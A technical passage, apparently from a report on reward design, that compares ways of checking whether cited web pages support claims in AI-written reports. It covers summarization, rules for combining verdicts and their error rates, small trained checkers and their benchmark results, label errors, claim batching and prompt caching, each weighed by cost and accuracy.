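HallDetect doesn't reduce the amount of text either. Each of its five scales covers the whole source, so checking one claim against a page of 10,000 tokens means processing up to 50,000 tokens. This is feasible only because the checker is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The tests used articles of at most about 800 words. The program truncates inputs that exceed the model's limit, so it would cut off the ends of the largest pieces of a long page.

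### Summarizing the page first

A cheap model can shorten the page instead of selecting passages from it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano summarize each cited page to reduce the cost of judging, and GPT-4.1-mini then compared the claims with the summary.

Sending summaries can save more money than sending passages. In the cost example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can read every page once for about $9 per step. Sending GPT-6 Astra a summary for each of the 9,216 claims adds $46, assuming 500 tokens per summary. The total is $55, plus the cost of writing the summaries, compared with $184 for sending Astra two passages per claim.

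However, a summary written without reference to the claims can leave out the facts needed to check them. A model that reduces 10,000 tokens to 500 will drop most table rows, footnotes and minor figures, which research reports often cite. The checker then rejects claims that the page supports. For this reason, Huang and colleagues have their checker generate follow-up questions about the document. Showing the claims to the summarizing model would help it keep the right details, but might also lead it to word the summary to agree with them.

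A summary can also introduce errors that a passage copied word for word cannot. If the cheap model takes Harwick's 41 gigawatt-hours from the 2022 column and reports it as the 2023 figure, the judge will accept the same mistake from the report writer. This may be fairly common, since two language models may well misread a confusing table in the same way. Chen and colleagues had people review the judge that scored how well reports covered their topics, but they report no such review of the summaries or the citation verdicts, so we don't know how much this problem affected their results.

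### Combining the verdicts

If the checker judges each passage separately, the program needs a rule for turning several verdicts into one. The usual rule accepts a claim if any passage supports it. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, write this as a maximum, with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported:

verdict on the document = max (verdict on passage 1, …, verdict on passage N)

The rule gives the checker more chances to accept a false claim. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unsupported claim with probability *e* for each passage. It correctly rejects the claim on one passage with probability 1 − e, and on all N passages with probability (1 − e)^N if the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false acceptance is therefore:

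1 − (1 − e)^N

| Passages checked | e = 1% | e = 2% | e = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 31 | 27% | 47% | 80% |

A checker that errs on only 2% of passages accepts a third of unsupported claims when it checks 20 passages per claim. To keep that share to 5%, it would need an error rate of about 1% with five passages and 0.26% with 20.

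The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same checker reads the same claim each time. With a 2% error rate per passage, the chance of at least one error across 20 passages ranges from 2%, if the checker errs on all of them or none, to 40% (N × e), if its errors never coincide.

The error rate also varies between passages. Godbole and Jia found that checkers were much worse at spotting unsupported claims that shared much of their wording with the source, and caught only about half of them in summaries and long answers. Retrieval tends to select passages worded like the claim, so the first few it returns may have an error rate well above the checker's average. Passages further down the ranking resemble the claim less and probably add less risk than the formula implies.

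A supported claim usually passes only if retrieval finds the evidence and the checker then accepts the claim. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, 81% of supported claims pass this way (0.9 × 0.9). The remaining 19% is almost twice the 10% that the checker alone would falsely reject. A few of those claims still pass because the checker wrongly finds support in another passage, which adds nearly two percentage points to the pass rate with five passages and e = 2%.

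A larger K helps retrieval but increases false acceptances. With five passages and these rates, balanced accuracy is about 86%. Suppose that 20 passages raise the chance of finding the evidence to 98%. The checker then accepts 88% of supported claims but also 33% of unsupported ones, and balanced accuracy falls to about 78%. A developer who judges passages separately should therefore keep K small and work on improving the ranking.

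A checker that reads the whole page can also accept false claims, since the page contains the same misleading sentences. Godbole and Jia ran a 7-billion-parameter checker on full documents and then on 500-token pieces with the "any passage" rule. With the pieces, it called claims supported about 6% less often, rejecting more unsupported claims but also more supported ones. In this test, losing evidence by cutting up the documents had a larger effect than the extra chances to accept a false claim.

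### When the support is in two places

The supported claims lost this way often drew on distant parts of a document. Godbole and Jia identified claims whose word pairs appeared in the document but not all in the same piece. For these claims, splitting the document changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time in 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%.

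Checking each passage separately can reject a supported claim even when retrieval and the checker are both perfect. Suppose the claim is that Harwick generated less electricity in 2023 although it ran more turbines, and one passage covers output while another covers turbines. Neither passage supports the whole claim, so the checker scores each one 0, and the maximum is also 0.

When a claim depends on facts from two passages, joining the passages into one prompt lets the judge see both facts together. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) compared this method with judging each passage separately on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from two articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short answers from the relevant paragraphs, and GPT-5 checked them. When GPT-5 judged each passage separately, the system wrongly blocked 35% of 203 unaltered answers. With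 the passages joined, it wrongly blocked 6.4%. Both versions caught all 264 answers into which Koomullil had inserted an error.

This result is convincing evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Elsewhere the paper gives it as a drop from 11% to 6%, which doesn't match the main comparison. HotpotQA also contains far more claims whose support is split across passages than an ordinary report probably does.

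Joining the passages also reduces the judge's verdicts from five to one, so the formula for repeated chances of error no longer applies, although five misleading passages can still mislead the judge. In the cost example, the number of calls per training step falls from 46,080 to 9,216, for about the same amount of text.

A judge that sees only selected passages may combine facts that don't belong together. If one passage gives Harwick's output and the next gives another plant's number of turbines, the judge may accept a claim that mixes the two. Keeping the passages in page order, with their headings and a mark where text is missing, should reduce this risk. The instructions can also require the judge to reject a claim unless the passages show that the facts concern the same plant.

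A middle course between separate verdicts and a joined prompt is to have a model extract information from each passage instead of giving a verdict. One of Xu and colleagues' tasks was to find the second-smallest number in a long text, so their system found the two smallest numbers in each piece and compared the results. To check that Harwick had the highest output of nine plants, a cheap model could report the highest output in each passage and a stronger one could compare the answers. This works only if the cheap model reads every passage that contains part of the table, which rules out keeping just the top five passages.

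## The case for small models trained to check claims

Checking whether a text supports a claim is a narrow task that needs only a yes or a no, so a developer who uses a general language model as the judge pays for unneeded abilities, such as writing code and translating poetry. The argument for small trained checkers is that a model with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters can learn to do this task almost as well as a much larger general model, at a tiny fraction of the price. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to compute rewards with large models, and note that several earlier projects used small checkers to score answers when training language models to be more factual.

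### How a small model learns to check claims

The first such checkers came from research on entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Entailment models had mostly been trained on short texts, so SummaC (2022) split a document into sentences or paragraphs, scored the claim against each piece and kept the highest score. AlignScore (2023) used longer pieces of about 350 words and trained a 355-million-parameter model on 4.7 million examples from entailment, question answering, summarization and other tasks.

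*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) argued that these checkers miss individual facts within a claim and do poorly when the support is spread across several sentences. In the paper's example, a speaker in an interview says that airlines will say weather and labor problems are both beyond their control. A second speaker accepts the excuse for weather but not for labor. A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. Three of the summary's four facts are correct, so a checker that only compares the gist will accept it.

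Existing datasets contained few cases like this, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 generate them in two ways. The first starts with a human-written claim from Wikipedia. A model splits the claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. GPT-4 then writes a short news article that includes all of these sentences but never states the conclusion. To create unsupported cases, it writes more articles, each omitting one of the sentences. A final check discarded the 53% of these articles that still supported the claim.

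One claim is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. For the fact about capacity, the two sentences say that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation doubled its capacity. The program also turns each fact into a separate claim and pairs every claim with every article.

| Article | "Over 5,000 were staying at the stadium" | "The stadium holds 3,000" | Whole claim |
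|---|---|---|---|
| Includes everything | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Omits the doubling | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Omits the old capacity of 1,500 | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Omits the size of the group | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

One claim and four articles give 12 training examples. Every claim appears with articles that support it and with very similar articles that don't, so the model can't succeed by matching words and has to check whether both halves of the evidence are present.

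The second method starts with news articles of about 500 words, so that the model also learns from text that people wrote. The program cuts each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence of at most 15 words. The program then removes each part's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. It also compares each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes support it in different words.

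Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples. Many of the labels are wrong. Three of the researchers reviewed 80 examples and, after settling their disagreements, agreed with about 79% of the labels. Even so, adding the new examples to 21,000 entailment examples raised the balanced accuracy of a 770-million-parameter model from 59.9% to 74.7%. Simply asking GPT-4 for a supporting article and an unsupporting one worked much worse, because models trained on that data did not learn to combine sentences.

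### What it saved

Tang and colleagues tested their checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets in which people had judged whether a text supports a claim. Their 770-million-parameter model averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the small model, about 450 times less.

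That $0.24 paid for 18 minutes on one graphics card at $0.80 per hour. The test documents average about 570 words, so the model read roughly 10 million tokens, at about $0.024 per million. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in the cost example, costs $0.30 per million. At the small model's rate, checking every claim in that example against its whole page would cost about $8,900 over the 4,000 training steps. Checking against two passages instead would cost about $1,800, compared with $737,000 using GPT-6 Astra.

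These figures include only the time when the card is busy. One card of this type would need 2.8 hours to check a single training step against whole pages, so finishing within 8 minutes would take about 21 cards. A developer who rents them for the entire run also pays for them while they wait for the next reports. But no provider limits how many tokens the cards can process per minute.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a checker does better when a program first splits each claim into atomic facts and accepts the claim only if all of them pass. For GPT-4, splitting raised balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and increased the cost from $107 to $212. For their own model, it lowered balanced accuracy by 1.4 points. Splitting lets a reward give partial credit for a partly correct sentence, but these results give little reason to split claims for accuracy alone.

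### The leaderboard in late 2026

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced a public ranking and added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. It announced Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, as the first leader. The model was trained on synthetic data generated by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open model, and it outperformed general models many times its size.

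In 2026 a new kind of model, the decision model, took the top places. It answers a question by choosing from a fixed list and giving a probability, without writing any text. Decision models aren't trained only to check claims, but developers can adapt them. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two open decision models and a service for training them further on a customer's own data. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the leading systems on November 15, 2026, as reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). The last three rows are Tang and colleagues' results from 2024. CNN contains summaries of news articles, ClaimVerify contains answers from AI search engines with the pages they cited, and WiCE contains Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite.

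| System | Parameters | Average | CNN | ClaimVerify | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | several models | 79.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 81.9 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 87.1 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 78.6 | 85.8 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 75.8 | 87.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | not given | 78.7 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 83.9 |
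| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | not given | 78.5 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | not given | 75.3 (ten datasets) | 66.7 | 67.6 | 80.4 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version (2024) | 770 million | 74.7 (ten datasets) | 69.9 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version (2024) | 355 million | 72.7 (ten datasets) | 63.7 | 77.4 | 67.6 |

The leading models have become much larger. nimble-v4-max has 27 billion parameters, 35 times as many as the larger MiniCheck model. On the ten datasets used to test both, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4% and MiniCheck 74.7%, while nimble-v4, with 9 billion parameters, averages 76.7%. The new models are much better on Wikipedia citations, but on citations from AI search engines, the 355-million-parameter MiniCheck beats five of the six decision models. On news summaries, the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck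 beats all six.

Small differences in the averages mean little. Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% interval about two points wide for their score, and the top five published systems lie within one point of each other. Systems with similar averages can also make different errors. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found Jev statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims at 1/187 of the cost, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra accepted 14.1%.

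### Why the best models do badly on news summaries

The six decision models with the highest averages score only 63.9% to 67.8% on CNN, while GauntletScore, a commercial product from Hobbs and Hinson's company, reaches 76.45%. GauntletScore divides a claim into parts and asks two decision models about them, then adds a leading general model unless the first two confidently accept the claim. It counts evidence against a claim only when two of the models agree.

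GauntletScore's advantage on CNN comes from catching more errors. Its two decision models, used alone, accept 97% and 98% of the supported summaries but catch 37% and 33% of the unsupported ones. GauntletScore accepts 95% of the supported summaries and catches 58% of the unsupported ones. Most of the errors that it caught and the first decision model missed were single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. AI agents made these readings of individual errors, and nobody checked them.

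The CNN texts average only 563 words, or about 750 tokens, which is short for a web page, though Hobbs and Hinson describe them as full-length articles. Documents in several of the other datasets are much longer. CNN's claims, however, are unusually long, averaging 58 words, against 11 to 29 in the other datasets of the original benchmark. A single wrong detail is harder to spot in a long claim because more correct text surrounds it. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 CNN claims that the first decision model got wrong, eight of them because it read the summary one sentence at a time.

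A developer who checks reports could send the checker one sentence at a time instead of a paragraph, but the benefit may depend on the checker. When Tang and colleagues split the CNN claims into atomic facts, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 66.7% to 70.1%, but their 770-million-parameter model's fell from 69.9% to 65.9%.

GauntletScore isn't good evidence that cheap models can solve the problem, since it used the general model on about 80% of the benchmark's claims. On a sample of CNN claims, the general model alone scored 75.0% and GauntletScore scored 77.1%, so GauntletScore's advantage over the decision models may come largely from the stronger general model. The sample is also small. CNN has only 57 unsupported summaries, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore's result runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

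### Errors in the benchmark

Some of those 57 summaries may be correct. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and had four language models check them. People then reviewed the 344 cases in which a model gave a convincing reason for disagreeing with the label. They found that 6.7% of all 1,749 examples were mislabeled and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a claim was supported only if the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

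CNN came out worst in the review by Seo and colleagues, with only 21 of its 47 unsupported summaries remaining in that category. If the same proportion applied to the leaderboard's test set, about 25 of the 57 unsupported summaries would be left. GauntletScore rejected 33 of the 57, so at least seven of the rejections counted as correct would be false rejections or matters of opinion. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and the reviewers looked only at cases in which language models disagreed with the label. But it suggests that the gap on CNN partly measures how well a system reproduces doubtful labels.

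Correcting the labels also made small checkers look less competitive. MiniCheck 7B ranked second among nine models before the corrections, ahead of OpenAI's o1, and fifth afterwards. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Under the original labels, the larger models had lost more points for answers that were right, or at least defensible. A small model trained on one style of labels may also agree with doubtful labels of that style.

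### Claims that need reasoning

Seo and colleagues added two harder datasets to the usual ones. CoverBench includes claims about financial tables and JSON data, and Hover has claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. MiniCheck 7B did much worse on both than o1 did with nine worked examples in its prompt. It scored about 60 on CoverBench, compared with 75 or 79 for o1 (two tables in the paper differ), and 75 to 77 on Hover, compared with 85 to 88 for o1. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it came within about four points of o1.

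Part of this weakness comes from the training data, which a developer can change. Seo and colleagues had a large model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it, and answer the question from another article. They repeated this to build chains of facts, and the model used these to write claims that need several articles to verify. To make unsupported claims, they removed some of the articles or altered a detail. They then trained ClearCheck, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 entailment examples. Compared with training on the entailment examples alone, adding the new examples raised the model's score from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, with little change on other benchmarks.

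Training ClearCheck took about five hours on eight graphics cards. The model can write out its reasoning before the verdict or give the verdict directly, and its overall score was 83.8 either way. Developers can therefore skip the reasoning and save computing time on every check. ClearCheck improved on tables but is still well behind o1, a model from 2024.

### From short documents to web pages

The documents in MiniCheck's training data averaged 189 words for the first method and 164 for the second, and none had more than 493. A page of 10,000 tokens has about 7,500 words, roughly 40 times the length of an average training document. The 770-million-parameter model splits such a page into 15 pieces of 500 words and accepts the claim if it judges that any piece supports it. If the model has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting an unsupported claim on each piece, and these errors are independent,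 it has a 26% chance of accepting the claim for the whole page. The smaller versions use pieces of about 400 tokens, which makes 25 pieces and raises the chance to 40%.

Even the two retrieved passages in the cost example are too long for the 770-million-parameter model to read at once. They contain about 1,500 words together, so the model would cut them into three pieces and might separate facts that the claim combines. ClearCheck's training examples had at most 2,048 tokens, so the passages would leave almost no room for the claim and the instructions. Clef accepts up to 64,000 tokens, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Tries to Outplay Jev With Open-Weight Clef Models* (2026). It can take the whole page in one piece, but a PDF of 131,072 tokens would need at least three pieces.

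A model that accepts a long text doesn't necessarily use all of it, as the tests of general models with 12 to 14 billion parameters showed. Hobbs and Hinson give some evidence that decision models have the same problem. Their two models had a balanced accuracy of about 80% on documents of under 200 words and between 74% and 75% on documents of 800 words or more. Each length range has a different mix of datasets, so harder claims may account for part of the drop. The longest range begins at only about 1,100 tokens, and the results don't show what happens at 10,000.

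The most relevant dataset is ClaimVerify, because it contains AI-written sentences and the pages they cite. Its documents average about 1,840 words. On this dataset, Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models accepted 92% and 91% of the supported claims, but also 45% and 42% of the unsupported ones. Labeling errors probably inflate these false acceptance rates. In Seo and colleagues' sample, the number of unsupported ClaimVerify examples fell from 50 to 35 after the review. If 30% of the unsupported labels in the test set were wrong and the first decision model accepted all of those claims, its false acceptance rate on the rest would be about 21%, which is still high for a reward.

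Neither the training nor the testing requires a model to combine distant evidence. MiniCheck's first method teaches a model to combine two sentences, but always within one short article. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, doesn't require combining widely separated evidence. A checker that reads 500-word pieces can't confirm the claim about Harwick's output and turbines, because the evidence for it is thousands of words apart. A high score on LLM-AggreFact therefore doesn't show whether a checker can handle such claims.

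The training articles are also continuous prose without tables. MiniCheck 7B scores about 60 on CoverBench, not far above the 50 that random guessing would give with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Tables that were flattened by a converter or split when the page was cut would be harder still.

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues tested the effect of menus, cookie banners and lists of related stories. If only a third of a cleaned page is main content, about 10 of the 15 pieces contain mostly other material. Most of that material is unrelated to the claim, so the risk of a false acceptance is probably low. Headlines of related stories are riskier, because they may repeat the claim's wording without its qualifications. MiniCheck was trained only on English data, and the researchers did not measure how well it works on pages in other languages.

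A developer could address several of these problems by training a checker on the kind of pages it will read. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. Their models did best when training ended with the human-written articles. The researchers think this order helped the models readjust to real documents after the synthetic ones. Their second method works on any text, so a program could remove table rows and footnotes from fetched pages just as it removes sentences from news articles. Having GPT-6 Astra label 14,000 pairs of claims and whole pages, at 10,000 tokens per page, would cost about $1,400 for the input text. That is less than the cost of two training steps in which Astra judges every claim against its full page. The base model would need to accept long inputs, and the checker would learn Astra's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

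## The case for checking many claims in one call

In the cost example, each cited page has three claims to check. A checker that takes one claim at a time reads all 10,000 tokens of the page three times. Checking the three claims in one call removes this repetition, and the judge still gets all the evidence. The argument for batching is that developers should therefore do it before they cut up the page or settle for a weaker judge.

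### Three techniques called batching

Developers use the word "batching" for several techniques that save different things.

Claim batching puts several claims into one prompt, after a single copy of the page. The judge model processes the page once, which saves tokens, and making fewer calls saves time. However, the judge writes all its verdicts in one answer, so a verdict can depend on the other claims in the list and on the verdicts before it.

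Parallel processing sends many prompts to a server at once. Each prompt still gives the judge one claim and its own copy of the page, so this saves time but no tokens. The server's arithmetic can vary slightly with the number of prompts it handles together, which may occasionally flip a borderline verdict, but there is no reason to expect a bias in either direction.

Providers' half-price batch modes process requests in parallel, but slowly. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that handles each request independently and finishes most batches within an hour, though some take up to 24 hours. If each training step waited an hour for its batch, 4,000 steps would take 167 days.

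Prompt caching, or prefix caching, also keeps the prompts separate. The server stores the results of processing a page and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. The developer still pays for the repeated tokens, but at a large discount. According to Microsoft, caching does not change the content of the output.

| Technique | Effect on tokens | Effect on time | Can it change verdicts? |
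|---|---|---|---|
| Several claims in one prompt | Fewer tokens | Fewer calls | Yes |
| Many prompts at once | None | Much less waiting | Hardly |
| Prompt caching | Same number, mostly at a discount | Faster start to each answer | No |

### Grouping claims by page

To batch claims, a program first removes tracking codes and section markers from each web address, so that addresses leading to the same page match. It then groups the claims by address. For each page, it writes a prompt with the instructions, the page text and a numbered list of claims, much as Shao and colleagues did when they tested DR Tulu. For the Harwick page, the first claim might be that the plant generated 41 gigawatt-hours in 2023 and the second that it supplies about 12,000 homes. The judge returns a verdict for each numbered claim, and the program resends any that the judge skipped.

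A claim that cites two pages belongs to two groups and can pass if either page supports all of it. If each page supports only half of the claim, it will fail in both calls. The program can send such claims separately, with both pages in the prompt.

Claim batching divides the amount the judge reads by the average number of claims per page. With 36 claims and 12 pages, that average is three, which accounts for the drop from $3.69 million to $1.23 million for GPT-6 Astra in the cost example. The saving is the same whether every page has three claims or some have one and others five, because the judge reads 12 pages either way. But batching saves nothing if a report cites a different page for every claim.

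The total bill falls a little less, because the judge still writes every verdict. With a one-sentence reason for each claim, the output costs $46 per step in both cases, and the total falls from $968 to $353, a factor of 2.7. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each claim, the total falls only from $1,382 to $768.

Checking several claims in one call also weakens the case for retrieval. When three claims share one reading, the whole page takes 3,333 tokens per claim, compared with 2,000 for two retrieved passages. With five claims, both methods take 2,000 tokens per claim, but a judge that reads the whole page can see every table, footnote and qualification.

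### Reusing a page the server has already processed

A developer who keeps one claim per call can still avoid paying full price for every reading of the page. A model computes intermediate values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. The provider can store these values. When another prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads them and processes only the new text.

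Providers charge one rate for storing a page and a much lower rate for each later reading. In multiples of the normal price of reading the page once, the cost of checking *n* claims in separate calls is:

cost = storage rate + (n − 1) × reading rate

The table applies the formula to the late-2026 rates in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and in the documentation from OpenAI and Google Cloud. Without caching, checking three claims costs 3 and checking ten costs 10. With claim batching, the cost is 1 in both cases.

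| Model | Storage rate | Reading rate | Three claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most models from GPT-5.6 on | 1.25 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 0.025 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 and later | 1 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.90 |

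Google's automatic caching gives the discount only when the server happens to find the stored text. Developers can also create a cache explicitly, which guarantees the discount but adds a charge for storage time.

In the cost example, caching reduces the price of reading with GPT-6 Astra from $3.69 million to $1.78 million. Claim batching costs about $550,000 less than caching, so a developer who chooses caching pays that much more to keep each verdict independent of the other claims. Caching with OpenAI or Anthropic raises the cost of reading a page with only one claim by 25%, so the program should cache only pages that it will use again.

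Caching requires the prompts to match from the first token, so the page has to come before the claim. Leung and colleagues' published prompts put the claim first and the page last. The researchers also make two calls for each pair of claim and page, with different instructions, to ask about relevance and factual support. Prompts for different claims therefore differ before the page begins, and caching would save nothing on page text. A better prompt would begin with general instructions and the page, and end with the claim and the question. Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that putting the claim last also helps the judge.

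Changing a prompt to suit the cache can change verdicts, even though caching itself does not. According to Harvey, a legal AI company, the evaluation company Vals changed the judge's instructions in Harvey's benchmark to make caching more efficient. Vals considers the changes purely technical. A developer who makes similar changes should compare the old and new prompts on claims with known answers.

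Anthropic makes a stored page available only after the first response has started, so three calls sent at once for the same page are all charged the full price. The program can avoid this by sending the first claim for every page, then the second, then the third. With 100 calls at a time and 5 seconds per call, it would return to each page after about two and a half minutes. Anthropic keeps a page for 5 minutes by default and OpenAI for 30. Both also let developers load a page in advance without asking for any output.

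Caching also helps with Anthropic's limit on tokens per minute, because cached text does not count toward it. Reading whole pages in the example takes about 12 million tokens per minute, but only about 4 million would count. Caching does not change the number of calls, which stays at 9,216.

Short pages may not qualify for prompt caching. OpenAI caches only prompt openings of at least 1,024 tokens for its newer models, and Anthropic's minimum for its newest models is 512. The typical German academic page has 337 tokens, so it falls below both minimums unless the instructions before it make up the difference.

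### Sharing pages between reports

The eight reports in a group answer the same question, so they probably cite some of the same pages. A program that checks them together can use this overlap. The table shows the cost of input text for one training step with GPT-6 Astra, first if no two reports cite the same page, and then if two reports cite each page.

| Method | No pages in common | Each page in two reports |
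|---|---|---|
| One claim per call, no caching | $922 | $922 |
| One claim per call, with caching | $445 | $269 |
| One call per page for each report, no caching | $307 | $307 |
| One call per page for each report, with caching | $384 | $207 |
| One call per page for all reports | $307 | $154 |

With this much overlap, caching alone is cheaper than batching the claims of each report separately. Putting claims from all the reports into one prompt is cheaper still, but it lets the reports affect each other's scores. If two of them give the same wrong figure for Harwick, the judge may treat their agreement as evidence that it is right. Caching avoids this problem because each report's claims can stay in their own prompts.

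### One pass for a whole response

Claim batching can also include extracting the claims. VeriScore, a 2024 system for scoring the factual accuracy of long answers, makes separate calls for each step. One model reads each sentence and extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute. VeriScore then runs a Google search for each claim, and another model compares the claim with the results. An average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so checking it takes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls, for a total of 60 calls and about 100 seconds.

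Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, trained one model to extract and verify claims in a single pass. The program uses each sentence of the response as a search query, without first extracting claims, and keeps the top ten results for each. It joins the snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link, into one text. For an average response, this text contains about 186 snippets and just over 4,000 tokens. VeriFastScore, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, then reads the response and the snippets and lists the claims, marking each as supported or unsupported.

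Rajendhran and colleagues used VeriScore to label about 9,000 training responses. They first trained their model on snippets from searches for individual claims, since VeriScore based its labels on those snippets. The model's accuracy dropped by about 20% when it received results from searches for sentences instead. A second round of training on both kinds of search results reduced this drop.

The paper reports that VeriFastScore has an overall speedup of 6.6 times over VeriScore, or 9.9 times without the searches. Both figures are higher than the paper's average times imply. VeriScore took 21.4 seconds to search and 83.0 to run its models, for a total of 104.4. VeriFastScore took 13.5 and 9.5, for a total of 23.0, which is about 4.5 times faster. The reported 6.6 may be an average of the speedups for individual responses. VeriFastScore also made 14 searches instead of 23, which reduced their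 cost by 39%.

VeriFastScore's scores for individual responses had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. When Rajendhran and colleagues averaged each of 12 language models' scores over 100 questions, the correlation rose to 0.94. The two methods agreed less on individual claims. VeriFastScore missed 15% of the claims that VeriScore found, labeled 17.6% differently, and gave 66% the same label. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, which also makes mistakes. The correlation of 0.80 also covers responses to many different questions, while group-relative training compares responses to the same question. Those responses may be closer in quality and harder to rank.

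Rajendhran's review of 401 claims found that 8.5% of the verdicts were wrong, and 76% of those errors were false acceptances. Many false acceptances involved snippets about a similar person or thing in another time or place. The model also left out claims in about 29% of the 21 responses reviewed. In half of those cases, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so most of the response went unchecked. A program that gives the judge a numbered list can detect such omissions.

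GPT-4o, a general model, did much worse at the same task, reaching a correlation of only 0.33 with three worked examples in its prompt. It missed 71% of the claims and found none in 29% of the responses. But its labels for the claims it did find matched VeriScore's about 70% of the time, compared with 79% for VeriFastScore. Most of its failure therefore came from extracting the claims. The result is weak evidence against giving a general model a ready-made list of claims to check, especially since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

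Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore too slow for feedback during training because it has to write out every claim. They tried to avoid this by training a version that gives only a score for the whole response. It was 75% accurate on the training data but only 45% on the test data, and they abandoned it.

### Many calls at once

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) made VeriScore fast enough for reinforcement learning without combining the calls. The original program mostly runs one step after another. Their version sends the extraction requests for all the sentences in parallel, then does the same with the searches for all the claims, and then with the verification requests. The wait is therefore roughly the time of one extraction, one search and one verification, however many claims there are.

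Servers running copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct handled both extraction and verification, and a program spread the requests among them. Checking a response took less than 5 seconds on average, compared with 2 minutes for the original. The speed comes from having more hardware available at once. This approach saves no tokens, and each token needs more computation than in VeriFastScore because the model is almost nine times as large.

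Handling the requests in parallel keeps each claim in its own prompt, but replacing VeriScore's original models can change the verdicts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the faster version as part of the reward in training and kept the original models for their final evaluation. Their trained model still improved on that evaluation, which suggests that the two versions agree well enough to be useful.

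In the cost example, running 1,000 calls at once instead of 100 would also cut the time for a training step's 9,216 calls from nearly 8 minutes to about 46 seconds. A provider may not allow that many at once, but a developer with enough hardware can run an open model without such a limit.

VeriFastScore and the parallel VeriScore read search snippets instead of full pages. Snippets often break off mid-sentence, and they come from whichever pages the search engine returns. The systems therefore test whether search results support a claim, and can accept a claim that its cited page contradicts. The 12 pages cited by a report in the cost example contain 120,000 tokens, about 30 times as much as VeriFastScore's usual evidence, so one call per page is a more realistic aim than one call per report, at least for a model of VeriFastScore's size.

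### Evidence from rubric scoring

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks against a piece of work, provide a closer test of claim batching. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) compares judging one criterion per call with judging the whole rubric in one call. The researchers had an AI agent complete 40 tasks from LAB, Harvey's benchmark of legal work, with 2,348 criteria in total, or about 59 per task. They had no human verdicts, so their reference was the verdicts Claude Opus 4.7 gave when judging one criterion at a time.

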